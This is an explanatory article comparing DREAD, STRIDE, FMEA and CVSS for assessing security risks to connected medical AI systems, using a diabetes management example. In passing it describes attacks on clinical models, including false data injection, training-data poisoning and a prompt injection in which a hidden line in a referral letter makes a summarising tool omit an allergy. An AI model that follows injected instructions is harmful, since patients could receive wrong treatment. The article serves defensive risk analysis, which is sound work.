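# Comparing risk analysis methods for medical AI security: which risk factors DREAD, STRIDE, FMEA and CVSS cover

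## What does a security risk analysis of medical AI have to judge?

A security risk analysis of a medical AI system estimates how likely a successful attack is and how much harm it would cause. Such a system contains a clinical model, which is a machine-learning model whose output informs diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. An adversarial attack manipulates the model's inputs, training data or instructions to make it give a wrong output or leak data. To judge these attacks, manufacturers, hospitals and researchers often use general-purpose methods. STRIDE and DREAD are Microsoft schemes for sorting and rating threats to software. FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, is an engineering method for studying how components fail. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives software weaknesses a severity score from 0 to 10. Each method covers only some aspects of an attack, so which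 attacks look dangerous depends partly on the method chosen.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale, which gives a rough idea of how many devices there are to protect. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) counted 521 devices in October 2022. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the research corporation MITRE, gives 1,357 entries for 30 September 2025. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the list has held 1,614 entries since its update of 4 September 2026, and the latest decision is dated 29 June. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports the same total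 and places 1,230 of the devices in radiology and 154 in cardiology.

The number of clinical models in use is almost certainly higher. The FDA compiles the list from AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that it is not comprehensive. The agency also regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

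### Vulnerability, threat and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a flaw in a glucose meter's firmware that lets an outsider change the readings it sends. A threat is the possible use of that weakness, for example to falsify the readings so that a patient takes the wrong dose of insulin. Elnawawy and colleagues define risk as the probability that someone exploits a vulnerability, together with the potential impact or loss. A 2010 definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST Risk Management Framework 2010*, also combines impact and likelihood. A modest vulnerability can therefore carry more risk than a glaring one that no attacker can reach.

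People use "risk analysis" to mean three different tasks. Threat identification, which STRIDE is used for, lists what an attacker might do to a system. Severity scoring, which CVSS is used for, gives a single known vulnerability a grade or a number. Full risk assessment covers a whole system in its actual setting; under NIST's guidance, it combines threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that CVSS is not a risk assessment model, although teams use it to prioritize threats.

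The difference matters because severity scores for individual components do not show the risk to the whole system. Elnawawy and colleagues give the case of a patient whose glucose meter has a flaw that lets an attacker write data and whose smartphone has a flaw that only lets an attacker read it. An attacker feeding false glucose readings into the system has to keep them physiologically plausible, or the system may reject them. The phone holds meal times, carbohydrate intake and the latest insulin dose, which help the attacker do this. An analyst who looked at each device alone would still rank the phone well below the meter. Similarly, permission to read an insulin pump's commands looks like a minor problem on its own, but it helps an attacker craft readings that succeed more often with the same or smaller changes.

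Outsiders cannot easily tell how many manufacturers look at the whole system. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices with machine learning, they found either no information about the security assessment method or a method they considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, but recent summaries mention security more often than old ones. A company may also have done work that its summary omits.

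### A connected system and the ways into it

A diabetes management system has the usual layout. A glucose monitor on the patient's body takes regular readings and sends them over Bluetooth to a phone app. The patient enters meals and insulin doses in the app, or other sensors supply further data. The app sends all of this over the internet to a cloud server, where the clinical model predicts the patient's blood glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system uses this prediction to calculate an insulin dose, which the app displays or sends to a pump. A physician may have a separate view of the same data.

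The monitor and the phone are peripheral devices, meaning sensors, phones, cameras or other connected devices that feed data to a clinical model. In a hospital, the peripheral device might be an endoscope camera or a scanner, and a clinician usually acts on the model's output, as the pump does in the diabetes system. The fully automatic version is still partly in the future. Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the automated insulin delivery systems then on the market did not use machine learning, though they expected this to change.

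An attacker can enter at almost any point along this chain.

| Part of the system | Possible way in |
|---|---|
| Sensor or camera | A firmware flaw that lets an attacker change readings; electromagnetic interference near a glucose meter; infrared light aimed at a camera |
| Wireless link | Interception of Bluetooth traffic, so that the attacker replaces readings on their way to the phone |
| Phone or attached computer | A flaw in the operating system that exposes stored data or admits malware, which can then alter images |
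| Network and cloud | A compromised router; a weak web service; ransomware on the cloud server; tampering with stored training data |
| Pump | Reading its commands to plan better false inputs, or interfering with the pump itself |

Many of these routes leave the clinical model and its server untouched. The model's manufacturer can secure its own product and still receive false data from someone else's product. It also cannot easily test for this in advance, because patients choose their own peripheral devices. DreaMed Advisor Pro, the diabetes app that Elnawawy and colleagues used as their example, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with any approved conventional meter.

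To see how general the problem is, Elnawawy and colleagues picked 20 FDA-authorised devices from 13 medical specialties and searched the literature for attacks on the kind of algorithm each one uses. They found at least one for every device. This evidence is limited because several manufacturers do not disclose their algorithms, so the researchers had to guess them from the devices' tasks. They also say that a published attack on a similar algorithm does not prove that a device is vulnerable. They demonstrated an attack that used false glucose readings on a public prediction model with recorded patient data, but they knew of no real attack on a glucose system. Concerns about hacking have already affected the use of pacemakers. One manufacturer recalled several models over hacking risks, and in 2013 the former US vice president Dick Cheney disclosed that he had had the wireless functions of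 his pacemaker switched off.

### The kinds of attack

In the most direct attack, the attacker slightly changes a reading or an image before it reaches a model in use, which changes the model's output. If the attacker changes a normal glucose value to a high one, for example, the system recommends insulin that the patient does not need. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, or false data injection when the false values enter through the devices that collect the data. Mitra and colleagues consider it the easiest kind of attack to carry out and the hardest to detect.

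In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers earlier, with the examples from which the model learns, so the errors are already in the model when patients and clinicians rely on it. This takes more false data than an attack at use time. Elnawawy and colleagues see hospitals as the main target because one set of cameras or sensors there collects data from many patients. Anyone who controls those devices for long enough can corrupt the data on which the hospital's model periodically retrains. Chase and colleagues add that a model that keeps learning during operation is more exposed than one that stops learning before release. With continuous learning, developers may skip the check against a fixed test set that could reveal the tampering.

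In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its legitimate user. A concealed line in a referral letter could make a summarising tool leave out an allergy. It is uncertain how far this affects authorised devices. Mesko writes that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a language model. This is difficult to confirm from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, because a July 2025 copy describes methods for identifying such devices as still under development. In August 2026 the FDA was still collecting comments on how it should regulate them. Outside the category of devices, Chase and colleagues list writing diagnostic summaries and visit reports among the clinical uses of language models, and a false sentence in either can affect a treatment decision.

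Extraction attacks try to obtain information. In membership inference, an attacker queries a model to work out whether a person's records were in its training data, which may by itself reveal a diagnosis. Other techniques reconstruct training data, copy the model, or extract secrets such as access keys. The immediate harm is often a loss of privacy or property, but Chase and colleagues note that attackers also use what they learn about a model to prepare further attacks.

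A risk analysis also has to cover attacks unrelated to machine learning, because clinical models run on ordinary software with the usual flaws. A ransomware attack on Elekta's cloud services disrupted cancer treatment at over 170 facilities without altering any predictions.

### Six factors

To compare such different attacks, an analyst needs to judge them all on the same factors. Six factors cover most of what the general-purpose methods measure, or what their critics think they should measure.

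| Factor | Meaning | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | How bad the consequence is if the attack succeeds | An unneeded dose of insulin can kill a patient, whereas a false bone-density result leads to a wrong diagnosis. |
| Exploitability | How little access, skill, equipment and time an attacker needs | An attack on a portable heart monitor may require someone within radio range, while one on a networked endoscope camera may work over the internet. |
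| Reproducibility | How reliably the attack works when it is repeated, on the same or another target | A pattern of false glucose readings that produces a wrong prediction for one patient may fail on the next. |
| Detectability | How easily the defender or clinician notices the attack or its effect before harm | A surgeon who relies on a nerve monitor during a spinal operation may have no time to question its output. |
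| Affected users | How many patients or other people one attack reaches | A falsified home meter endangers its owner, but poisoned data from a shared hospital camera can affect every patient whom the retrained model assesses. |
| Ease of mitigation | How readily someone can remedy the vulnerability or its effects, and who | A hospital cannot itself repair a flaw in the computer that came with its retinal camera if the software vendor issues no patch. |

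Risk rises with damage, exploitability, reproducibility and the number of affected users, and falls with detectability and ease of mitigation. Unlike detectability, discoverability (how easily an attacker finds the vulnerability) raises the risk, although security writers sometimes use "detection" for both.

The factors also relate to different parts of the definition of risk. Exploitability and reproducibility mainly concern likelihood, while damage and affected users mainly concern impact. Detectability and ease of mitigation are harder to assign to either, because they determine how much of the possible harm occurs and how long the danger lasts. Two attacks with the same likelihood and the same worst case should still be judged differently if a nurse would spot one within minutes and nobody would ever spot the other.

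### Why medicine changes the judgement

The worst outcome of an attack on a clinical model is an injury or a death. Elnawawy and colleagues estimated the worst case for each of their 20 devices and marked eight as potentially fatal because they are used in emergencies and an expert would not have enough time to check their output. An outage can also cause harm, since it may interrupt a course of radiotherapy.

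Analysts have little evidence for these estimates of the damage an attack could do, though, because researchers have seldom measured how medical AI devices affect patients even when they work. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as mortality or readmission.

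Variation between patients makes the other factors harder to judge. Physiological data differ widely even among people with the same condition, so a false value can look like a real reading from an unusual patient. A clinician who knows the patient's history might notice the false value, but many devices are used in emergencies or rare procedures, where that history is not available, and others are used at home with no clinician watching. The same manipulation can also seriously harm one person and do little harm to another, so a single damage score for an attack is at best a rough average.

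A risk analysis also has to consider the age and hardware limits of the equipment. Large devices such as scanners stay in service for many years and may run outdated hardware and software, while small ones often lack the power and memory for stronger protection. Changing the built-in security of some implants would require a medical procedure. Elnawawy and colleagues examined an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that takes its images from a retinal camera, which comes with a computer running Windows 7. They found no known flaws in the camera, but Windows 7 has several, and the vendor decided not to patch one of them because it assumed that most users would move to Windows 10. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notification that about 53% of connected medical and other networked devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities.

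A repair may also depend on several organisations. Manufacturers and hospitals have long shared responsibility for the security of medical devices, and Chase and colleagues describe how cloud services add further parties. The manufacturer may now itself run part of the device on another company's servers, which it can test only under that company's rules.

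## What do STRIDE and DREAD say about a threat?

Microsoft created STRIDE and DREAD for its own software teams to use in sequence. *Writing Secure and Hack Resistant Code* (LeBlanc and Howard, 2003) describes a process in which the team draws a model of the application, sorts the threats to each part with STRIDE, works out the conditions each threat needs, and ranks the threats with DREAD.

### The six categories of STRIDE

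*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced STRIDE and recommended that every Microsoft product team use it during design. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modelling at Microsoft, writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on system resources, such as files or data in transit. Because a patient is not a system resource, a STRIDE analysis covers patient injury only if the analyst adds it.

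Each of the six STRIDE categories covers threats that violate one security property. The pairs below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), and the examples come from the diabetes system described earlier.

| Threat | Property violated | Example in a diabetes system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (impersonating someone or something) | Authentication | A nearby laptop poses as the patient's monitor |
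| Tampering (changing data or code) | Integrity | Someone alters a reading on its way to the phone |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Non-repudiation | An employee changes a dose setting and denies it, and there is no log to prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the meal and insulin records on the phone |
| Denial of service | Availability | Ransomware locks the cloud server and the predictions stop |
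| Elevation of privilege (gaining capabilities without permission) | Authorization | A patient's account acquires an administrator's rights on the server |

STRIDE's categories overlap. David LeBlanc, who documented STRIDE and DREAD with Michael Howard in *Writing Secure Code*, reviewed both methods in August 2007 on his Microsoft blog, *David LeBlanc's Web Log*. He wrote that elevation of privilege tends to imply spoofing and repudiation, and may also involve the other three categories. He still found STRIDE useful because it helps people focus a discussion about a specific problem.

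### From a diagram to a list

Microsoft at first asked its teams to brainstorm threats and found that they did better with some structure. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling* (2006), describe the procedure that resulted. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the designer trusts and parts that the designer does not. The analyst then goes through the elements one at a time and checks each against the categories that usually affect its kind:

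| Element | Categories to check |
|---|---|
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Interactor | Spoofing, repudiation |

A minimal version of the diabetes system has two interactors (the patient and the monitor), two processes (the app and the cloud prediction service) and one data store. It has seven data flows: one from monitor to app, and one in each direction between patient and app, app and service, and service and store. That makes 4 + 12 + 3 + 21 = 40 combinations to check. Real diagrams are usually bigger. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) gives a typical range of 10 to 150 elements. It does not claim that the table applies everywhere. According to the paper, Hernan and Howard derived the table from an unpublished analysis of reported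 vulnerabilities, and it concentrates on problems for which Microsoft issues updates.

Whether STRIDE covers an attack through a medical device's peripherals depends partly on how the analyst draws them. The link from monitor to app is a data flow, and STRIDE lists tampering as a threat to data flows, so Elnawawy and colleagues' objection that STRIDE does not account for attackers who exploit peripherals is too broad. But if the app's manufacturer draws the monitor as an interactor, which is natural for another company's product, the table lists only spoofing and repudiation for it. A firmware flaw that makes a genuine monitor send false values is neither of these, and it does not alter the data in transit. Hernan and colleagues would catch the flaw by modelling the monitor's side of the boundary separately, but here that side belongs to another company. They also concede that checking the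 parts does not prove the whole secure, because threats often appear only when someone joins systems together.

A STRIDE analysis produces a list of threats. For example, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data, and used STRIDE to compile 57 threats. Each entry has a number, a title, a category and a description. The list includes both theft of a model and a guessed password, but nothing in the entries shows which is worse or more likely. Kohnfelder and Garg had called identifying threats only the first step of a security analysis.

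### How DREAD rates a threat

DREAD adds the numeric scores that STRIDE lacks. LeBlanc traced it to a security drive for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, while the University of Wisconsin course chapter *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team. According to Shostack (2008), Microsoft added DREAD to its process around 2002.

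In DREAD, the analyst rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, usually on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. Discoverability means how easily an attacker, rather than a defender, can find the vulnerability. LeBlanc counted the work and access needed to launch an attack only under exploitability, not under reproducibility.

Numbers like these need anchors, meaning descriptions of what a 5 or a 10 stands for. Huang and colleagues used the following ones.

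| Factor | Anchors |
|---|---|
| Damage | 0 none; 5 information disclosure; 8 individuals' non-sensitive data compromised; 9 non-sensitive administrative data compromised; 10 system or data destroyed, or system unavailable |
| Reproducibility | 0 nearly impossible; 5 complex; 7.5 easy; 10 very easy |
| Exploitability | 2.5 advanced technical skills; 5 available attack tools; 9 web application proxies; 10 a web browser |
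| Affected users | 0 none; 2.5 an individual; 6 a few; 8 administrators; 10 everyone |
| Discoverability | 0 hard to discover; 5 open requests can reveal it; 8 publicly known; 10 obvious, for example in an accessible page or form |

These anchors suit office software. The damage scale has no entry for injury or death, so there is no proper score for a falsified reading that kills a patient. If an analyst treated the reading as compromised personal data, it would get an 8, two points less than an outage of the same app. A medical team could write its own damage scale, but then its scores couldn't be compared with anyone else's.

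There are two common ways to combine the ratings. *Writing Secure Code* uses the mean of the five. Huang and colleagues use the sum, out of 50, and call 1 to 10 low, 11 to 24 medium, 25 to 39 high and 40 to 50 critical. Both methods put threats in the same order, since the sum is five times the mean, but the labels can differ. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, rated tampering with a trained model at 6, 4, 5, 5 and 6, for a mean of 5.2, and labelled it a medium risk. The sum is 26, which is high on Huang and colleagues' scale.

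### What averaging does to a lethal attack on one person

DREAD averages five ratings, so a point of damage counts as much as a point of any other factor. Suppose one attacker can kill a patient by feeding false readings to the patient's insulin system, and another can push pop-up advertisements to every user of the app. The ratings in this example are invented, and three of the five are the same for both attacks.

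| Factor | False readings, one death | Pop-ups for all users |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 | 3 |
| Reproducibility | 8 | 8 |
| Exploitability | 6 | 6 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 31 | 33 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 6.6 |

DREAD ranks the advertisements as the greater risk. If the team fixes everything that scores above 6.5, it removes the advertisements but leaves the potentially lethal false readings unfixed. If the false readings affected every patient, their mean score would be 8.0. Lowering the affected users score from 10 to 1 reduces the mean by 1.8 points, however high the damage score is.

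Something similar happens in the scores published by Huang and colleagues. They give compromise of the host computer 8 for damage, 5 each for reproducibility and exploitability, 2.5 because it affects an individual user, and 0 because it is hard to discover. The total is 20.5, a medium risk. If it affected every user, it would score 28, a high risk.

LeBlanc found that DREAD can give a nuisance and a catastrophe the same mean score, which he called "an obvious malfunction". A well-known nuisance rated 1 for damage and 10 for everything else has a mean of 8.2. A flaw rated 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else also has a mean of 8.2, even if, in his example, it causes the heat death of the universe.

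LeBlanc's replacement gives damage more weight. Each factor is low, medium or high, counted as 1, 2 or 3. Severity starts at the damage level, then rises by two points if the levels for reproducibility and affected users add up to more than 4, or by one point if they add up to exactly 4. Exploitability and discoverability, which he thought varied too much from one customer or one day to the next, only raise the priority of the repair afterwards. The scheme ranks the two attacks above in the right order, with the lethal one at severity 4 and the pop-ups at 3. However, an attack on one person can never reach the top severity of 5, because a low rating for affected users limits the increase to one point. That limit is probably sensible for a web server but hard to defend for an insulin pump. LeBlanc warned readers not to apply this or any other system without thinking, and said that Microsoft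 was making little use of it.

### Why Microsoft moved away from DREAD

LeBlanc admitted that neither method came from rigorous academic work, but he thought DREAD's factors were reasonable and that the problem was averaging their scores. Shostack was harsher in 2008. He wrote that people at Microsoft added DREAD because threat modelling "obviously" needed some way to manage risk. He said that, for software, DREAD seemed to add numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation.

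*The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that without calibration, one rater may give a 6 where another gives a 7, and a fixed cut-off such as 6.5 makes that difference decide whether a flaw gets fixed. People also tend to underrate how easily outsiders will find bugs in their own product. If someone publishes a flaw, its Discoverability rating can go from 1 to 10 overnight, which alone would raise an overall score of 5.5 to 7.3 even though the software has not changed.

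This instability caused trouble at Microsoft. DREAD worked poorly for flaws that outsiders reported, so the company needed another ranking for those, and the two rankings repeatedly conflicted on the same bug. Shostack says these conflicts led the company to switch to a bug bar, a table of written criteria for assigning bugs to severity classes. He also doubted that the number of affected users should matter much, because a flaw that lets an attacker run code in Flight Simulator deserves a repair even though far more people use Word. DREAD also omits the cost of a repair, which matters when a team has to choose among several repairs.

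Mauri and Damiani write that experts no longer recommend relying on DREAD alone because its ratings are so subjective, but that it is still used for quick preliminary assessments. They see a drawback in bug bars too, which are not always easy to explain to people without security expertise.

### A compromised component and the whole system

Elnawawy and colleagues raise a different objection, that DREAD does not show how a weakness in one connected component endangers the rest. They argue that if an attacker compromises a glucose meter or a phone, DREAD cannot properly distinguish reading the data from changing it, or show the actual damage in either case.

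The DREAD damage rating depends largely on how the analyst words the threat. "An attacker reads the patient's meal records" will get a low rating, and "an attacker uses the meal records to make false glucose readings plausible, and the patient receives an overdose" will get a high one. DREAD allows either wording and has no step that would lead an analyst from the first to the second. Elnawawy and colleagues' criticism is fair on this point.

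Howard and LeBlanc's original sequence included a step that could help. Before rating a threat, the analyst was to draw a threat tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions needed to reach it branching out below. In one of their examples, an attacker reads login details from an unencrypted connection and uses them to pose as the user, so information disclosure leads to spoofing. The phone and the glucose meter fit the same pattern. An analyst who draws the tree may see that the phone matters, but only if the diagram already includes the phone. The objection therefore applies mainly to DREAD used without a tree.

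### Dividing up "tampering": STRIDE-AI

Elnawawy and colleagues object that STRIDE labels several ways of manipulating a clinical model's input as tampering, without saying how the attacker did it. The list compiled by Huang and colleagues supports this objection, since 22 of its 57 threats are under tampering, including prompt injection, poisoned training data, attacks on databases, and even users' blind trust in a model's output.

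STRIDE-AI, an extension by Mauri and Damiani, makes finer distinctions. It starts from the things a machine-learning project produces and uses, which they call assets.

1. The analyst lists the assets at every stage of the model's life, from the first requirements through data collection, training and tuning to deployment and maintenance. They include raw data, labelled data, validation data (used to check the model during training), the trained model file and the deployed model.
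2. For each asset, the analyst works out how it can fail, with questions borrowed from FMEA: what is it supposed to do, what could go wrong with it, how could someone misuse it? Labelled data fail, for example, if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels.
3. The analyst matches each failure to a security property, which Mauri and Damiani redefine for machine learning. Availability now means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from noise. A model that runs but returns nonsense has lost it.
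4. Each property leads to its STRIDE category, and the analyst then checks under what conditions the threat could become real.

Classifying threats by asset as well as by STRIDE category separates attacks that plain STRIDE groups together. Flipping labels is tampering with labelled data. Manipulating the validation set, which can end training too early, is tampering and denial of service against a different asset, and poisoning a model file is a threat to the trained model. These attacks call for different defences, as Mauri and Damiani show with a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. The devices that collect the readings sign them digitally, so an attacker cannot insert false readings unnoticed. The signatures don't protect against flipped labels, because the company adds the labels later. A hospital that trained a model on signed glucose readings would have the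 same gap if its staff entered the diagnoses afterwards.

STRIDE-AI helps much less with false data fed to a model already in use, the attack Elnawawy and colleagues had in mind. Mauri and Damiani place such attacks under deployed models, an asset to which they assign all six STRIDE categories, so the analyst learns nothing from the category. They also mention stealthy changes to raw data that mislead a deployed model, but they do not include tampering among the threats to raw data. The label still does not show whether the attacker used a firmware flaw, a Bluetooth interception or electromagnetic interference near the meter, so an analyst has to work that out in a threat tree. The solar example is also the only full demonstration in the paper, and Mauri and Damiani did the analysis themselves, so it gives no evidence that another team would find the same threats.

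The final ranking again uses averaged DREAD scores, but with a suggested change that would help in medicine. The analyst can rate the severity of each failure separately and use that rating as the minimum severity for any threat that causes the failure. If a wrong insulin dose has the highest severity as a failure, then an attack that produces one keeps that severity even if it reaches only one patient.

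## What does FMEA measure, and what happens when the failure is an attack?

Failure mode and effects analysis comes from reliability engineering, which usually deals with parts that break. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) traces it to a US military standard of 1949 and cites uses in software from 1979 and in health care from 2002. The analyst rates each possible failure on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity corresponds to damage, and detection corresponds to detectability, which DREAD does not rate. Occurrence, or how often the failure happens, is the most problematic rating when the failure is an attack.

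### From a failure to a number

A team fills in a table with one row for each failure:

1. The team sets the scope and lists the system's components. Hospitals often list the steps of a clinical process instead, such as scanning a patient or approving a treatment plan.
2. For each component or step, the team writes down the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong. A glucose monitor, for example, can send readings that are too high.
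3. The team records the causes, the effects and the existing controls. The monitor's sensor may have drifted, the patient may receive unneeded insulin, and the app may already reject values that jump too fast.
4. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10.
5. It multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), which can run from 1 to 1,000.
6. It chooses actions for the worst failures, then estimates what their ratings would be after the change.

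A higher detection rating in FMEA means that the failure is harder to detect, so higher ratings mean more risk on all three scales. In *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model* (2026), which applies FMEA to running a hospital, a 1 means that staff will very likely detect the failure in time and a 10 means that they very likely won't. Many papers label the column "detectability", even though a high score means the failure is hard to detect.

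The detection rating also depends on which controls the team counts. Most radiotherapy departments that publish FMEAs follow TG-100, a 2016 report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025), TG-100 recommends rating failures as if there were no quality assurance. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a full programme of standard checks and leaves out only the check being evaluated.

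Teams also have to decide at what score to act. The department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* (2025) requires a reduction for scores above 250 and recommends one from 125, based on its own experience. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026) uses a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the list manageable. Hindmarsh and colleagues list two studies that used the same rating scheme with cut-offs of 75 and 300.

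### What the multiplication hides

Suppose a team rates a rare but potentially fatal failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Its RPN is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. A second failure causes moderate harm and gets 5 on every scale, so its RPN is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the team acts only on RPNs of 125 or more, it will address the second failure but not the potentially fatal one.

Some reduction for rarity is reasonable, because a rare failure carries less risk than a frequent one of equal severity. But the ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without fixing the distances between them. Multiplication treats a severity of 10 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 5, though the scale establishes only that it is worse, and a death is surely more than twice as bad as a moderate injury. Multiplication also makes the effect of a one-point change in any rating depend on the other two.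 For the lethal failure above, raising occurrence from 2 to 3 adds 50 to the RPN, while lowering severity from 10 to 9 subtracts 10.

Published tables contain similar reversals. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed software that plans radiotherapy. They gave the maximum scores for severity and difficulty of detection to a physician approving a plan without a comprehensive review, but rated its occurrence at 3, for an RPN of 300. Wrong positions for the jaws, the metal blocks that limit the beam, had a severity of only 7 but an RPN of 420, because their occurrence score was the maximum.

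Tied RPNs are also common, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three ratings. Rangel and colleagues found an RPN of 72 both for treatment with a seriously wrong version of a plan (severity 9) and for a collision between parts of the treatment machine (severity below 8).

### Replacing the number

The simplest remedy is a separate rule for severity. Rangel and colleagues, following TG-100, selected every failure with a severity of 8 or more, as well as those in the top quarter by RPN. One weakness of the top-quarter rule is that adding or deleting other rows in the table can move a failure into or out of the top quarter.

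In 2019 the American and German car industry associations introduced action priority, a look-up table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most and detection least. The team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one, while a low one needs only monitoring. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) adapted the idea to the different rating scales that radiotherapy departments use.

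Rangel and colleagues compared action priority with the older approach on 63 possible radiotherapy failures, which nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres had rated. For the main comparison, they combined each failure's highest severity rating, lowest occurrence rating and mean detection rating. Action priority selected seven failures, and the older approach selected the same seven plus 23 more. Rangel and colleagues regard the shorter list as an advantage because it focuses attention on fewer failures and took less than half the time to produce.

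However, the shorter list can omit a severe failure if the team thinks it is rare. Of the 23 extra failures, 16 had a severity of 8 or 9, including a collision with a patient, and action priority put them all in the low category. The result also depended heavily on how the physicists' ratings were combined. Action priority selected eight failures with mean ratings and 38 with the highest ratings, while the older approach selected 24 and 30. This is hard to reconcile with Rangel and colleagues' view that action priority is less sensitive to differences in scoring.

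Health care has its own variant, Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis, which DeRosier and colleagues published in 2002 for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team rates severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplies them into a hazard score of up to 16. It then works through a decision tree:

- Is the hazard score at least 8? If not, is this a single-point weakness, meaning that this one failure would bring down the whole process? If the answer to both is no, the team stops.
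- Does an effective control already exist? If so, the team stops.
- Is the hazard so obvious that staff will notice it without a control? If so, the team stops. Otherwise it has to act.

This method handles rare catastrophic failures better than the RPN does. A lethal failure with the lowest probability scores only 4 × 1 = 4, but it stays under consideration if it is a single-point weakness. False glucose readings would meet that condition in an insulin system that relies on one monitor. Detection is also judged last, as yes or no, so a middling detection rating can't offset a high severity rating.

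### An attacker has no failure rate

A team can use tests, repair records and returned devices to estimate how often a sensor drifts, and it can correct the estimate later. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) describe such a correction in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, for a machine at the University Hospital Würzburg that uses AI to adapt a radiotherapy plan to the patient's anatomy on the day of treatment. They had to guess the occurrence ratings before the first treatment, then recorded 126 irregularities during the first year and rated the failures again. Problems with planning templates ranked higher the second time because they had happened more often than expected.

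Records like these provide little information about attacks. An attacker can wait for a night when few staff are on duty, repeat whatever worked, and change methods after the manufacturer repairs a flaw. Years without an incident may only mean that nobody has tried. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) concludes that the occurrence rating matters little to security engineers because it reflects the likelihood of faults, not attacks. They can still use the severity ratings and the recorded causes to decide which attacks to examine first.

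The detection rating also needs rethinking, because an attacker will choose readings that look plausible, whereas a broken sensor often produces ones that look absurd. The invented ratings below are for a monitor that sends falsely high glucose values.

| Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor drifts | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| An attacker changes the values; the team has no attack on record | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
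| An attacker changes the values; the team expects someone to try | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 |

The second and third rows describe the same attack. It ranks below the drifting sensor or far above it depending on its occurrence rating, which the team has no data to set.

FMEA also has no rating for the number of affected users. Rangel and colleagues suggest adding this as a fourth factor, because an error in the planning software can affect many patients before the next check, while a mistake in transferring one plan affects one person. Their examples are ordinary faults, but the factor would matter at least as much for attacks such as data poisoning. Elnawawy and colleagues mainly object that FMEA, like DREAD, misses how a compromise spreads from one component to the rest.

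### Adding attackers to the table

Several methods combine the analysis of faults and attacks. Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which Schmittner and colleagues developed, stays closest to FMEA. As *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes it, the analyst lists threat modes for each component next to its failure modes, and vulnerabilities and possible attackers next to the ordinary causes. For an attack, four new ratings replace occurrence:

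attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

risk = severity × attack probability

FMVEA rates the attacker's motivation and capabilities, and the system's reachability and unusualness. An analyst can at least check whether a component is on a network, but can only guess the attacker's motivation. Because FMVEA adds the ratings, a determined and skilled attacker raises the probability even for a component that is almost impossible to reach. FMVEA also omits FMEA's detection rating, which DREAD lacks too.

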